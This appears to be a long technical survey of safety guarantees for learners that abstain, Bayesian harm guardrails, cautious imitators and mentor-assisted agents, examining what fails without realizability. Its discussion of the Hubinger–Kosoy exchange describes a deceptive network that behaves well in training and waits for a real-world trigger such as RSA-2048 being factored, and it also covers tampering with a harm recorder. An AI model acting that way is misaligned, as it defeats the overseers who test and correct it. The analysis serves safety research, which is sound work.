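Zhang and Chaudhuri study the case where the truth isn't in the class H but differs from some rule in H on at most l inputs. If the learner is allowed k mistakes and k is at least l, the total number of mistakes and abstentions is at most e·(k + 1)·|H|^(1/(k+1−l)), where |H| is the number of rules in the class and e is about 2.718. If k is smaller than l, no finite limit on abstentions is possible in general.

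| Mistakes allowed, for 2^20 rules | Limit on abstentions if the truth is in the class | Limit on mistakes and abstentions if the best rule is wrong on one input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,575 | none |
| 1 | 2,048 | about 5.7 million |
| 2 | 305 | about 8,350 |
| 3 | 128 | about 1,100 |
| 4 | 80 | about 430 |

The impossibility result holds even for a class with a single rule. Suppose the rule is "everything is safe", it has at most one exception, and the learner may not make any mistakes. The adversary presents new cases one at a time. If the learner ever predicts "safe", the adversary makes that case the exception. If the learner abstains, the adversary labels the case "safe", and the next case could still be the exception. The learner therefore has to abstain on every new case. Zhang and Chaudhuri show that randomising between predicting and abstaining doesn't help.

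This argument works only if new cases never run out. If the dial had only 101 settings, the furnace learner could ask about each one once and remember the answers. As long as the right labels didn't change, it would never make a mistake, and it wouldn't have to assume anything about the shape of the true rule.

Infinite classes can be worse. Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that for some classes with Littlestone dimension d, a learner can keep its abstentions finite only if it is allowed at least l + d mistakes. So even when the class contains the truth (l = 0), the learner may have to risk d mistakes.

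As with D, someone has to know l before the learner starts. The theorems also treat all mistakes alike. If the single exception to "everything is safe" is a catastrophe, a permitted mistake could be that catastrophe, which abstaining is meant to prevent.

### Putting a price on abstention

Another approach assigns a fixed loss c to each abstention and a loss of 1 to each mistake. *Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017) gives the learner K pairs of rules, each with one rule to predict labels and one to decide when to abstain. Over T rounds, the learner's expected total loss exceeds that of the best pair by at most √(2(c² + 1)·T·ln K). This bound holds even if an adversary chooses the cases and labels and no pair is right.

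With 2^20 pairs, a loss of 0.1 for each abstention and a million rounds, the learner's total loss exceeds that of the best pair by at most about 5,300, or 0.0053 per round. This is a regret bound, so the learner can still do badly if every pair does.

The penalty for abstaining, c, also determines which risks are acceptable. If c is 0.1 and the penalty for a mistake is 1, the system minimizes its expected penalty by answering whenever the chance of a mistake is below 10%. A system that answers a thousand cases, each with a 9% chance of a mistake, is following its objective and will be wrong about 90 times.

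A designer can get an absolute guarantee by setting a very small loss for abstaining and including a pair that always abstains, but the guarantee is weak. With c = 0.0001, that pair's total loss over a million rounds is only 100, so the learner's total loss is at most 100 plus a regret of about 5,270, whatever the truth is. Each mistake adds a loss of 1, so the bound still permits more than 5,000 mistakes, while a system that always abstained would make none.

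In this setting, the learner sees the right label only when it predicts, which is the reverse of KWIK learning. Cortes and colleagues mention a self-driving car that returns control to the driver, and a voice assistant that asks the user to rephrase a question. Abstaining in these cases doesn't reveal whether the system's own answer would have been right. But the learner does see its mistakes, so a furnace controller of this kind would find out that 0.9 is unsafe after running the furnace at that setting. The KWIK version would never receive that label.

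### Unfamiliar and adversarial inputs

The furnace learner first failed because it trained on settings below 0.6 and was then given one at 0.9. Several recent guarantees allow such changes between training and use. Shafi Goldwasser and co-authors showed in 2020 how a learner can handle a batch of test cases chosen by an adversary, as long as the learner sees the whole unlabeled batch before answering. The learner looks for rules that fit the training data but disagree about many of the test cases, and it abstains where they disagree. If the true rule is in a class of limited complexity, the learner makes few mistakes on the batch and rarely abstains on cases like those it trained on.

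Surbhi Goel and co-authors (2023) studied a stream of random cases into which an adversary inserts others. The learner isn't penalized for abstaining on an inserted case, but it isn't told which cases those are. The number of errors then depends on the class's VC dimension, a measure of complexity for random data, instead of its Littlestone dimension. Thresholds on a continuous dial, for example, have a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension. The learner must know the distribution of the ordinary cases unless the class has VC dimension 1. The result also requires that a rule in the class produced every label, including those of the inserted cases.

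Both results rely on realizability to make disagreement a reliable warning. If the furnace learner's class contains only thresholds, adding 0.9 to an unlabelled test batch produces no disagreement, because every threshold that fits the training data labels 0.9 safe. A test that compares the new settings with the training data could detect that 0.9 is far outside the tested range.

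## Does a Bayesian bound on harm survive a missing true theory?

The furnace learner abstains when the rules that fit its data give different answers. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose blocks an action if the risk exceeds a set limit under any theory the data still support. They compare this to a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally consistent with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could underestimate the danger, because the right member may be in the minority. The highest risk that any member predicts can't be an underestimate, because it is at least as high as the right member's prediction.

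Real theories are not equally plausible, so the guardrail needs a rule for choosing the committee.

### The top set

When theories are ranked from highest to lowest posterior weight, a theory belongs to the top set if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all theories ranked above it. Suppose four theories have weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, and α is 0.1. The theory with weight 0.30 has a third of the running total of 0.90, so it is in the top set. The theory with weight 0.08 has about 8% of the running total of 0.98, so it is not. Lowering α to 0.05 would include it.

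The running total never exceeds 1, so every theory with a posterior weight of at least α is in the top set. The true theory therefore stays in the set if its weight never falls below α.

### Why the truth keeps its weight

Unlucky data can lower the true theory's weight. The proof bounds how far the weight can fall by tracking its inverse. Suppose a coin is fair, and a learner gives a weight of 1/2 each to "fair" and "always heads", so the inverse of the weight on "fair" is 2. If the coin lands heads, the weight on "fair" falls to 1/3 and its inverse rises to 3. If it lands tails, the weight rises to 1 and the inverse falls to 1. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the inverse is still 2 on average after the flip.

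The general argument is just as short. Let w_t be the truth's current weight, μ(z) the probability that the truth gives to the next observation z, and ξ(z) the probability that the Bayesian mixture gives to it. After observing z, the learner's inverse weight for the truth is

(1/w_t) · ξ(z)/μ(z).

We average the next inverse weight by multiplying it by μ(z) and summing over all z with μ(z) > 0. The μ(z) cancels, which leaves 1/w_t times a sum of the mixture's probabilities, and that sum is at most 1. The inverse weight therefore never increases on average, so it is a supermartingale.

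By Ville's inequality, the probability that a nonnegative supermartingale ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. Bengio and colleagues explain this using a share whose price never rises on average. If the probability of the price reaching 1/δ times its starting value were greater than δ, an investor could expect a profit by buying at the start and selling at that point. The inequality implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its prior weight w. If w is 0.01 and δ is 5%, the weight has at least a 95% chance of never falling below 0.0005.

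The designer therefore sets α below δ · w. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is then in the top set at all times, and

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm in the top set,

at every time and in every context. The data don't have to be independent, so the bound can cover an agent whose own actions affect what it sees.

The paper also proves a weaker bound that needs no top set. This bound is the highest product of posterior weight and predicted harm over all theories, divided by δ · w. With w = 0.01 and δ = 5%, a theory with a weight of 0.1 that predicts a 1% risk is enough to raise the bound to 2, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. For independent data, the theory with the highest product eventually predicts at least the true risk, but the theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed.

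The true theory also has to be right about what counts as harm, which the data may not settle. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs, and a rival predicts when the system records harm. While the recorder works, their predictions are the same, so their relative weights don't change. If the recorder fails, the rival starts to gain weight relative to the other theory. With a small enough α, both theories are very likely to be in the top set until the first failure. Bengio and colleagues suggest that if the true theory counts tampering with the recorder as harm, the system could avoid the first instance of tampering.

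### An exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a bandit with 10 actions, each with 10 known yes/no features. An unknown subset of the features adds to the average reward, so there are 1,024 theories, one for each possible subset, and the agent starts with equal weight on each. Rewards are noisy. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends, so seeking high rewards conflicts with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, and each guardrail ran for 10,000 episodes.

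| Guardrail's estimate of harm | Result |
|---|---|
| Probability under the true theory (a "cheating" benchmark) | Almost no explosions with a strict limit on risk, many with a limit of 10% |
| Average over the posterior | No explosions with a strict limit, frequent explosions with looser ones |
| Highest in the top set, α near 0 | Few explosions but little reward, because it blocks almost every action |
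| Highest in the top set, α near 1 | Frequent explosions, because it rarely blocks anything |
| Prediction of the theory with the highest product of weight and harm | About as cautious as the top set with a low α |

Even the cheating guardrail fails at a limit of 10% because risk accumulates across actions. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% risk of an explosion, has a 93% chance of causing one.

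For intermediate values of α, the top-set guardrail performed much like the posterior average, but these values are far too large for the theorem's guarantee to hold. The true theory has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires an α below about 0.00005, and the theorem guarantees nothing when α is above about 0.001.

The top set's estimate was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees. But at large α, this was mostly because it overestimated the risk of the safer actions. For actions with a true risk of 50%, the estimate was usually too low. A guardrail can therefore have a high overall success rate and still fail on the most dangerous actions.

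The true theory was one of the 1,024 in every episode, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when it is missing.

### Two false theories

Suppose a machine produces two independent observations in each round. A routine signal is on half the time, and harm occurs in 1% of rounds. The class contains only two theories, A and B, with equal prior weights.

| | Routine signal on | Harm | KL divergence from the truth, per round |
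|---|---|---|---|
| Truth (not in the class) | 50% | 1% | 0 |
| Theory A | 50% | 0.01% | 0.036 nats |
| Theory B | 70% | 1% | 0.087 nats |

Before the first round, both theories are in the top set and the bound on harm is 1%, which is exactly right. But A is closer to the truth in KL divergence, so each round adds an average of 0.051 nats to its log-odds against B. After 200 rounds, the expected log-odds are 10.2 nats, which corresponds to odds of about 27,000 to 1. If α is 0.001, B leaves the top set when the odds pass 999 to 1. The bound then falls to 0.01%, a hundred times too low. A guardrail with a limit of 0.1% would block the machine at the start but let it run once B has left the top set.

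After 200 rounds, the log-odds have a standard deviation of 8.8 nats across runs. B is out of the top set in about two-thirds of runs by then, and in about 98% after 1,000 rounds. A lower α only delays B's exclusion. With α at one in a million, the expected log-odds reach the exclusion threshold after about 270 rounds instead of about 135.

The harm does count against A. In 200 rounds, the machine causes harm twice on average, but under A the chance of two or more harms is about 1 in 5,000. Underestimating harm lowers A's expected log-likelihood by 7.2 nats relative to the truth, while being wrong about the routine signal lowers B's by 17.4 nats.

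The supermartingale proof fails for B because the probabilities no longer cancel. If B were true, the odds of A against B would be multiplied by exactly 1 on average each round. Here the average factor is 1.19, and the excess over 1 comes entirely from the routine signal. If the class also contained the true theory, with a prior weight of one third, that theory would stay in the top set forever with probability at least 99.7%, and the bound would never fall below 1% while it was there.

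The bound can hold even when every theory in the class is false. If B put the routine signal at 60% instead of 70%, its divergence would be 0.020 nats, lower than A's. The bound would then settle at the correct 1%, although both theories would still be false. Whether the guardrail works therefore depends on how well B predicts a signal unrelated to harm.

The rarer the harm, the more accurate B has to be about everything else. If the true risk is 1 in 10,000 and A puts it at one in a million, A's divergence is only 0.00036 nats. B then loses if it puts the routine signal at 52%, even if it gets the risk exactly right.

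### Does anything degrade gracefully?

Bengio and colleagues remark that their convergence result for independent data can be restated for the KL-closest theories when the true theory is missing, and in the example the posterior settles on A. But restating the harm bound with A in place of the true theory guarantees only that the guardrail's estimate will eventually be at least as high as A's. A's estimate is 0.01%, so this guarantee doesn't limit the real risk.

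*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned draft that the forum LessWrong rejected automatically, objects that without realizability there is "no approximately-correct fallback, no graceful degradation". *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* similarly says that reinforcement-learning bounds that assume realizability or completeness become vacuous when those assumptions fail, and that the algorithms may then produce bad policies "without warning".

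The objection is right about the theorem as stated, which doesn't apply if w is zero. The error can also be much larger than a factor of a hundred. If theory A put the risk at one in a million, it would still be closer to the truth in KL divergence than B, and the bound would eventually be 10,000 times too low.

It is wrong, however, that no fallback is possible, because a small change to the proof provides one. Suppose the class contains a false theory h with prior weight w′, and two conditions hold:

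- On every possible data sequence, h gives at least a fraction κ of the true probability.
- In every context, h puts the probability of harm at no less than 1/c of its true value.

The ratio of the mixture's probability to the true probability is a supermartingale that starts at 1, even if the truth is outside the class. With probability at least 1 − δ, this ratio never exceeds 1/δ, so the weight of h never falls below δ · κ · w′. If α is below δ · κ · w′, h is always in the top set, and the true risk is at most c times the highest risk in that set. With κ = 1/10 and c = 2, the bound still holds, but the designer has to make α ten times smaller and double the guardrail's estimate.

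Few false theories meet the condition on κ for long. Theory B meets the condition on harm with c = 1, but after 200 rounds it typically assigns the data only about 3 × 10⁻⁸ times their true probability. Like the earlier bounds for nearly true hypotheses, the fallback therefore works only for a limited time unless h's routine forecasts become accurate fast enough.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* describes another fallback, PAC-Bayes bounds, which certify the expected performance of a distribution over policies even if no policy in the class is optimal. When realizability holds, they are usually looser than bounds that use it, and a prior far from all good policies can make them vacuous. They also certify an average, while the top-set bound covers every context.

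### Is the argument circular?

The LessWrong draft also argues that nobody can check realizability independently. That would require verifying that the class contains a theory that models the world in enough detail to predict harm. For a system with an open-ended range of tasks, the draft equates this with verifying that the system's world model is adequate, which is the problem the bound was supposed to solve.

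The argument isn't circular, because knowing that a class contains the true theory is much less than knowing which theory is true. In the exploding bandit, the designer knows that one of 1,024 lists generates the rewards, and the guardrail has to protect the agent before anyone knows which list it is. The theorem bounds the harm using only the designer's limited knowledge.

The objection is much stronger for an AI system in the open world, where nobody can list the possible theories. Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, suggests a prior that weights each theory in proportion to 2^-L, where L is the length of its description in bits. He writes that this prior would include a correct hypothesis, "or at least the best hypothesis that a human could conceive". The theorem covers only the correct hypothesis, and the best one a human could conceive might be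 wrong about harm in the way that theory A is.

Even if such a broad class contains the truth, the bound may be too conservative to use. If the true theory takes 100 bits to describe and has a prior weight of 2^-100, a 99% guarantee requires an α below 10^-32. The top set can then contain a vast number of theories, and any one of them can block an action. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, since some simple theories may fit an arbitrarily large dataset and still predict harm from harmless actions.

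*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) also relies on a universal prior. Its agent returns control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes optimisation risky. The paper proves that the agent's own optimising policy won't trigger any given event with a short description until a mentor has done so. This guarantee, too, depends on the true environment being in the mixture.

A real system would also have to approximate the posterior. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* (2024), a co-author of the harm-bound paper agrees that obtaining the Bayesian oracle is the hard part, and describes the goal as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) studies how errors in an approximate mixture affect an agent's decisions to defer. It gives a conservative threshold at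 which the agent defers whenever the ideal agent would. This helps with errors in approximating the ideal agent, but the ideal agent's own prediction error is controlled only if the true environment has positive prior weight.

### Theories of part of the world

A theory that explains all the data will usually be too large to compute with. Bengio and colleagues therefore ask for bounds that need only partial explanations, like the cautious accounts people give of what could go wrong. They hope such bounds would also remove the need to put prior weight on a single model that is right about everything.

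The two-theory example shows why this could work. Suppose the learner scores A and B on their forecasts of harm and ignores the routine signal. After 200 rounds, the expected log-odds favour B by 7.2 nats, or about 1,400 to 1. The supermartingale proof applies again, because B gives the true probability of harm and the proof no longer uses any other probability. Realizability is still necessary, but only for the law that gives the probability of harm in each context.

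In an open world, the law that determines harm may be almost as hard to represent as the world itself. A theory of harm that ignores everything else can't use what the system has learned about chemistry to predict that an untried mixture is poisonous. If the theory uses that knowledge, mistakes in the chemistry can make its forecasts of harm wrong.

LawZero, the AI safety organisation Bengio founded, published two papers in 2026 on a system that uses partial explanations. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that proposes causal explanations and a separate estimator that assigns probabilities. Together they make explicit only the parts of a world model that matter for a question. If two theories fit past observations equally well, the system averages over them instead of using the more pessimistic one. With equal weights on A and B, the average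 risk is about 0.5%, whereas the top set gives the true value of 1%.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the formal argument. An "Explainer" proposes small sets of relevant statements, a predictor estimates how likely they are to be true, and the system averages the results. The paper calls the Explainer "a computational-efficiency device, not an independent source of truth". The argument still requires at least one causal model in the class to be correct. The paper's justification is that the class allows programs of any length, so it should be able to express every known scientific model. Neither paper derives a harm bound from partial theories.

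The 2026 safety theorem instead bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The bound is the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, in any group with similar training losses. The second is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. According to the paper, neither number can be computed directly in practice.

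A predictor is "dangerous" here if deploying it behind its guardrail raises the risk of harm too much, as measured by the ideal Bayesian posterior. If the class contained only A and B, that posterior would settle on A, so A's estimate of harm would determine which predictors count as dangerous. The paper separately assumes that a guardrail based on the exact posterior is adequate, and says its theorems don't settle whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards.

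## How safe is an imitator that cannot represent the person it copies?

A system that copies a careful person doesn't need a correct theory of what causes harm, as a guardrail would, because the person already avoids dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues designed such an imitator for a world that never resets, where it can't learn by failing and starting over. It only has to represent the demonstrator. Cohen announced the work in a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, and pointed out there that an imitator can be bigger than the person it models. Realizability is therefore a more modest assumption here than for a model of the whole world.

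### How the imitator chooses an action

Each hypothesis is a policy that the demonstrator might be following. Before every action, the imitator goes through four steps:

1. It updates the weights of the policies by Bayes' rule, using only the actions that the demonstrator chose.
2. It forms the top set with a cutoff α, as the guardrail does with theories.
3. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any policy in the top set gives to that action.
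4. It takes each action with that lowest probability. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it queries, which means that the demonstrator picks the action.

Suppose the top set contains two policies. One turns left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, and the other gives each turn 0.5. The imitator turns left with probability 0.5, turns right with 0.3 and queries with 0.2. If the 0.7 policy is the true one, the car turns right with probability 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.36, 1.2 times the demonstrator's probability.

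More generally, as long as the true policy is in the top set, the imitator's own probability for an action can't exceed the demonstrator's. Including queries to the demonstrator, the action's total probability is at most 1 + θ times the demonstrator's, where θ is the chance of a query at that step. So if the demonstrator would never take an action, the imitator won't either.

### What the theorems promise

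The demonstrator may act at random and may take the whole history into account, as long as the true policy has a positive prior weight w. Three of the theorems matter most for safety:

- With probability at least 1 − α/w, the true policy stays in the top set forever.
- The expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12), where |A| is the number of possible actions.
- As the probability that the demonstrator would cause some event within t steps goes to zero, so does the probability that the event happens under the imitator while the true policy is in the top set. This requires the world and the demonstrator to react to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

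With w = 0.01, α = 0.0001 and two actions, the true policy stays in the top set with probability at least 0.99, but the bound on queries is about 4.8 × 10¹⁵. At one action per second, an imitator that always queried would stay within that bound for about 150 million years. The bound also allows queries to continue forever if they become rare enough. A query probability of 1/√t at step t satisfies it, but leads to about 2,000 queries in the first million steps and a total that grows without limit.

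The theorem on unlikely events is even looser. With the same numbers, its bound for an event in the first step is below 1% only if the demonstrator's probability of causing that event is below about 10^-340,000. In practice, the theorem is useful mostly for events that the demonstrator has zero probability of causing.

In an experiment, the imitator did far better than these bounds. The demonstrator was a travel agent who recommended restaurants to three clients. Each client wanted a particular random mix of four features and would quit if the recommendations clearly didn't match it. There were 531,441 possible policies. With α at 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator made about 487 queries on average in 32,768 steps, and no client quit in 20 runs. Clients asked for a recommendation on about three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator queried on about 4% of requests. If all policies start with equal weight,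 the theorem's bound for this experiment is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The true policy was in the class in every run.

Some of the gap between theory and experiment is unavoidable. A comment on the forum post describes a worst case with N equally likely policies, in which the imitator has to query N = 1/w times. Each answer may rule out only one policy, as in the earlier class where each rule labels exactly one input positive.

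The cutoff α also has to be low enough to keep the true policy in the top set. Another commenter imagines 10¹⁰ equally likely policies that all predict the demonstrator perfectly until one moment, when every policy except the true one would kill the demonstrator. If α is 10⁻⁴, only 10,000 of the tied policies fit in the top set, so the true policy has a one in a million chance of being among them. If α is below 10⁻¹⁰, all of them fit and the true policy can trigger a query.

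### A warning light that no policy can read

Suppose the demonstrator drives a car and brakes if and only if a warning light comes on. The imitator's sensors don't record the light, so no policy in its class can depend on it. The top set contains two policies. In every situation, one brakes with probability 0.02 and the other with probability 0.01, and each proceeds otherwise.

When the light comes on, the lowest probabilities assigned by any policy in the top set are 0.98 for proceeding and 0.01 for braking, so the imitator proceeds 98% of the time, brakes 1% and queries 1%. If the true policy were in the top set, the imitator would never proceed.

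The imitator is also no more likely to query when the light is on, because the two policies disagree by the same amount whether it is on or off. Suppose the light is on in 1% of situations. The demonstrator's answers then fit the policy that brakes 1% of the time, which gains an average of 0.0031 nats on the 2% policy with each query. If the two start with equal weight and α is 0.0001, the 2% policy drops out of the top set after about 3,000 queries, or 300,000 steps. By then the car has driven past the light about 2,900 times. The imitator never queries again after that, and it drives past 99% of the lights.

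Adding one policy that reads the light would prevent this, provided that policy was in the top set. It assigns zero probability to proceeding at the light, so the imitator would brake 1% of the time and query the demonstrator 99% of the time. When queried, the demonstrator would brake, and each such answer would raise the new policy's odds relative to the others by a factor of at least 50.

The two original policies make the same mistake, though neither is hostile. Taking the lowest probability over several policies only helps if at least one of them is right. A commenter on the forum post raised this problem for practical systems, which might train several neural networks and treat them as the top set. Networks trained in similar ways can make the same mistakes. Cohen agreed and said he claimed a solution only in theory, for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

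### The best approximation in the class

Cohen and colleagues think it plausible that a weaker form of their guarantee still holds: if the best approximation to the demonstrator rarely causes certain bad events, the imitator will rarely cause them too. This would not help in the warning-light example, where the best approximation itself drives past the light 99% of the time.

One can prove something close to the conjecture for a single action. The imitator's probability of taking an action is at most the lowest probability that any policy in the top set gives it. Suppose the demonstrator never takes a certain dangerous action, and the best approximation gives that action a probability of at most one in a million in every situation. Then the imitator takes it with probability at most one in a million, as long as the best approximation stays in the top set.

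But a false policy can drop out of the top set, as theory B did in the guardrail example. The theorem that keeps the true policy in the set doesn't cover a policy that is only close to the true one.

Over several steps, the conjecture can fail even if the best approximation stays in the top set. Suppose a driver passes an obstacle in two steps, going left both times, and the car crashes if the two steps go in different directions. The best policy in the class copies the driver closely elsewhere but passes this obstacle on the right, choosing right with probability 0.99 at each step. Another policy, which is worse elsewhere, goes left at the first step and right at the second, each with probability 0.99.

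The driver never crashes, and the best policy would crash 2% of the time driving alone. With both policies in the top set, the imitator crashes 98% of the time. The policies disagree at the first step, so the imitator nearly always queries the driver, who goes left. At the second step both policies favour right, so the imitator turns right and hits the obstacle.

Vanessa Kosoy argues in the comments on the forum post that a series of actions can be dangerous even if each action comes from a harmless hypothesis. Under realizability this can't happen, because one safe policy limits the imitator's choices at every step.

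### The exchange with Evan Hubinger

The forum post presents the imitator as an answer to the inner alignment problem, the risk that training will select a model with its own goals. Such a model might predict the demonstrator perfectly until a false prediction would do lasting damage. If the true policy is in the top set, its prediction will then differ from the false one, and the imitator will query the demonstrator.

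Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment", first objected that the analysis assumed the problem away, since nobody can guarantee that a trained network is a perfect Bayesian. He withdrew the objection after another commenter explained that the Bayesian updating represents the training process rather than the trained model. But he still expected most of the danger to come from differences between real training and Bayesian updating.

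To apply the idea to neural networks, Kosoy proposed training a network on many synthetic worlds drawn from a prior that favours simple ones, and rewarding it for predicting only when it can be confident. Hubinger replied that a deceptive network could behave well in training and wait for a sign that it was in the real world, such as someone factoring RSA-2048, a very large number from a public factoring challenge.

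Kosoy answered that under realizability there is no such sign, because the real world is drawn from the same prior as the training worlds. Hubinger did not see at first why realizability mattered, but after Kosoy defined the term, he agreed that the difficulty lay there and seriously questioned whether the assumption could hold in practice.

Hubinger's doubt is reasonable even when the prior includes the real world. Kosoy estimates that testing in n synthetic worlds can reduce the probability of failure to around 1/n, but that is an average over the prior. If the real world has prior weight w, the bound for it is only about 1/(nw). Lowering this bound to 1% would take about 100 million test worlds if w is 2^-20, and about 10³² if w is 2^-100. If w is zero, testing gives no bound for the real world, however many test worlds are used.

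### Imitation without realizability

The simplest way to imitate someone is behaviour cloning, which fits a policy to recordings of the demonstrator and then lets it act alone. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that if the policy errs with probability ε per step in situations the demonstrator encounters, its total error over T steps can be of order T²ε, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar situations where it errs at every later step. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, that is about 10 errors per run, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not compound.

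In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published a remedy that doesn't assume realizability. It relies on repeated refitting, as in the helicopter example, but here the demonstrator provides the right actions for the situations the imitator reached. Cohen and colleagues explain that the imitator's average regret shrinks at the same rate as that of the online learner used for the fitting. The method needs a bounded loss and an environment that restarts, so a crash must add only a limited loss and the car must be restored afterwards.

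This is an agnostic guarantee, so it depends on how good the best policy in the class is. In the warning-light example, even if the demonstrator labeled every situation correctly, the imitator would still have no policy that brakes at the light without braking everywhere else.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies how much the length of a run matters when the demonstrator is outside the class. Its results also cover language models, because predicting the next word is a form of behaviour cloning. The paper measures error by the squared Hellinger distance between the imitator's and the demonstrator's distributions over whole runs, which is zero if the two are identical. If the demonstrator never causes some event, the imitator causes it with a probability no higher than the squared distance.

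When the class contains the demonstrator's policy, the policy that gives the recordings the highest probability has a squared distance of at most 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n, with probability at least 1 − δ, where |Π| is the number of policies and n is the number of recorded runs. For 2^20 policies and δ = 1%, about 370,000 runs bring this bound down to 0.0001. The bound doesn't depend on the length of a run.

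Under misspecification, the squared distance from the demonstrator can grow with the number of steps, H. Rohatgi and colleagues show that even when some policy in the class has a squared distance of only ε², the same method can select one whose squared distance is of order ε²H. With ε² = 0.0001 and H = 1,000, that is around 0.1, so an event that the demonstrator never causes could happen in about one run in ten.

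The result can be worse if some policies give an action zero probability. Suppose a policy matches the demonstrator except that it rules out an action the demonstrator takes once in a million runs. As soon as that action appears in the recordings, the policy's likelihood is zero and the method rejects it, however bad the alternatives are. A Bayesian imitator would likewise give the policy zero posterior weight.

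How much of this growth is avoidable depends on what the learner can compute:

| Method | How many times larger the squared distance can be than the best policy's, apart from sampling error |
|---|---|
| Standard fitting by likelihood | At least of order H, and without limit in the worst case |
| A modified objective that uses the demonstrator's probabilities for each action | About H, up to logarithmic factors |
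| A statistical method called the ρ-estimator | A constant, whatever the value of H |
| A polynomial-time method for linear models with two possible actions | H/K, rounded up, for any fixed number K |

The recordings therefore contain enough information to stop errors from growing with the length of the run. But the ρ-estimator is impractical because it has to minimise over one set of policies while maximising over another. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that any method that adds up a separate loss for each step must have a factor of at least order H. This result also covers the objectives used in online imitation, where the imitator can ask for labels as it goes.

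For a standard class of linear models, no efficient algorithm can do much better than this barrier, assuming a common conjecture in cryptography. Learning is efficient when the class contains the demonstrator's policy.

The extra factor of H also disappears for standard fitting if some policy in the class is close to the demonstrator in χ² divergence, a stricter measure than Hellinger distance that heavily penalises giving too little probability to what the demonstrator does. But the χ² divergence can be infinite even when the Hellinger distance is small, as happens with the policy that rules out a one-in-a-million action.

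### Traps and mentors

An agent that tries to earn rewards, rather than copy someone, has to find out which actions are good. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. An agent that knows nothing else can't tell which is which, and it gets only one try. It needs prior knowledge, a way to undo mistakes, or someone to ask.

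Several theories rely on a mentor, though they differ in what they need from it. Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning (2019) and Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent (2020) both use Bayesian inference to decide when to ask the mentor. The agent in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) instead compares its current situation with earlier ones in which it asked.

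| Approach | Assumption about the mentor | Other main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation (Cohen and colleagues) | The mentor's policy has positive prior weight. It need not be safe or skilled, because the guarantee is relative to it. | The world treats an action the same way whoever chose it. |
| Delegative reinforcement learning (Kosoy) | The mentor never takes an unsafe action, takes an optimal action with at least some minimum probability, and behaves as one of the hypotheses predicts. | The true environment is one of finitely many hypotheses and has finitely many states. |
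| Pessimistic agent (Cohen and Hutter) | The mentor may be suboptimal. The agent aims to do at least as well in the long run. | The true environment is in the class. |
| Help in unfamiliar situations (Plaut and colleagues) | The mentor follows one fixed policy from a known class of limited complexity. It may be suboptimal. | What the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. |

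Kosoy's assumption about safety is strict because her agent can outperform its mentor. An imitator takes a rare action about as rarely as the demonstrator does, but a reward-seeking agent might take it every time because it looks like the best action the mentor has shown to be permissible. In the comments on the forum post, Cohen asked Kosoy about a mentor who falls into a trap with probability one in a billion. She confirmed that her theorem then puts no limit on the agent's chance of falling in. She added that the proof extends easily to a mentor whose unsafe actions are much rarer than their optimal ones, and that a related version of her theory doesn't require any probability to be exactly zero.

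The pessimistic agent scores a plan by its lowest expected reward across the environments in its top set, so a plan scores badly if it would be disastrous in even one plausible environment. Plaut and colleagues point out a weakness in the agent's reward guarantee, which compares the agent and the mentor from the agent's current situation onwards. The agent can therefore satisfy the guarantee after falling into a trap, like the controller that destroyed its power plant.

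The 2024 paper by Plaut and colleagues measures performance by the chance of avoiding catastrophe. At each step, every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to keep the product of these probabilities, over the actions it takes, close to the mentor's. The agent never sees the probabilities and learns only from what the mentor does when asked. The share of steps on which it asks must shrink to zero as the number of steps grows.

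Without a restriction on the mentor's policy, an agent that rarely asks the mentor for help cannot be guaranteed to avoid catastrophe. Suppose situations are random numbers from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. Each section has one right and one wrong action, and knowing which is right in some sections doesn't help in the others. The wrong action carries a risk of catastrophe of up to one in 20,000, and one in 40,000 on average. An agent that acts a million times and asks 1,000 times has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it acts wrongly about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000, whereas the mentor would certainly avoid it.

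If the mentor's policy is in a known class that is learnable online, the agent's total extra risk and its rate of asking for help both go to zero. The agent follows a standard online learner but asks for help when no earlier answer recommended the learner's chosen action in a similar enough situation. The learner limits the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits the harm from each one.

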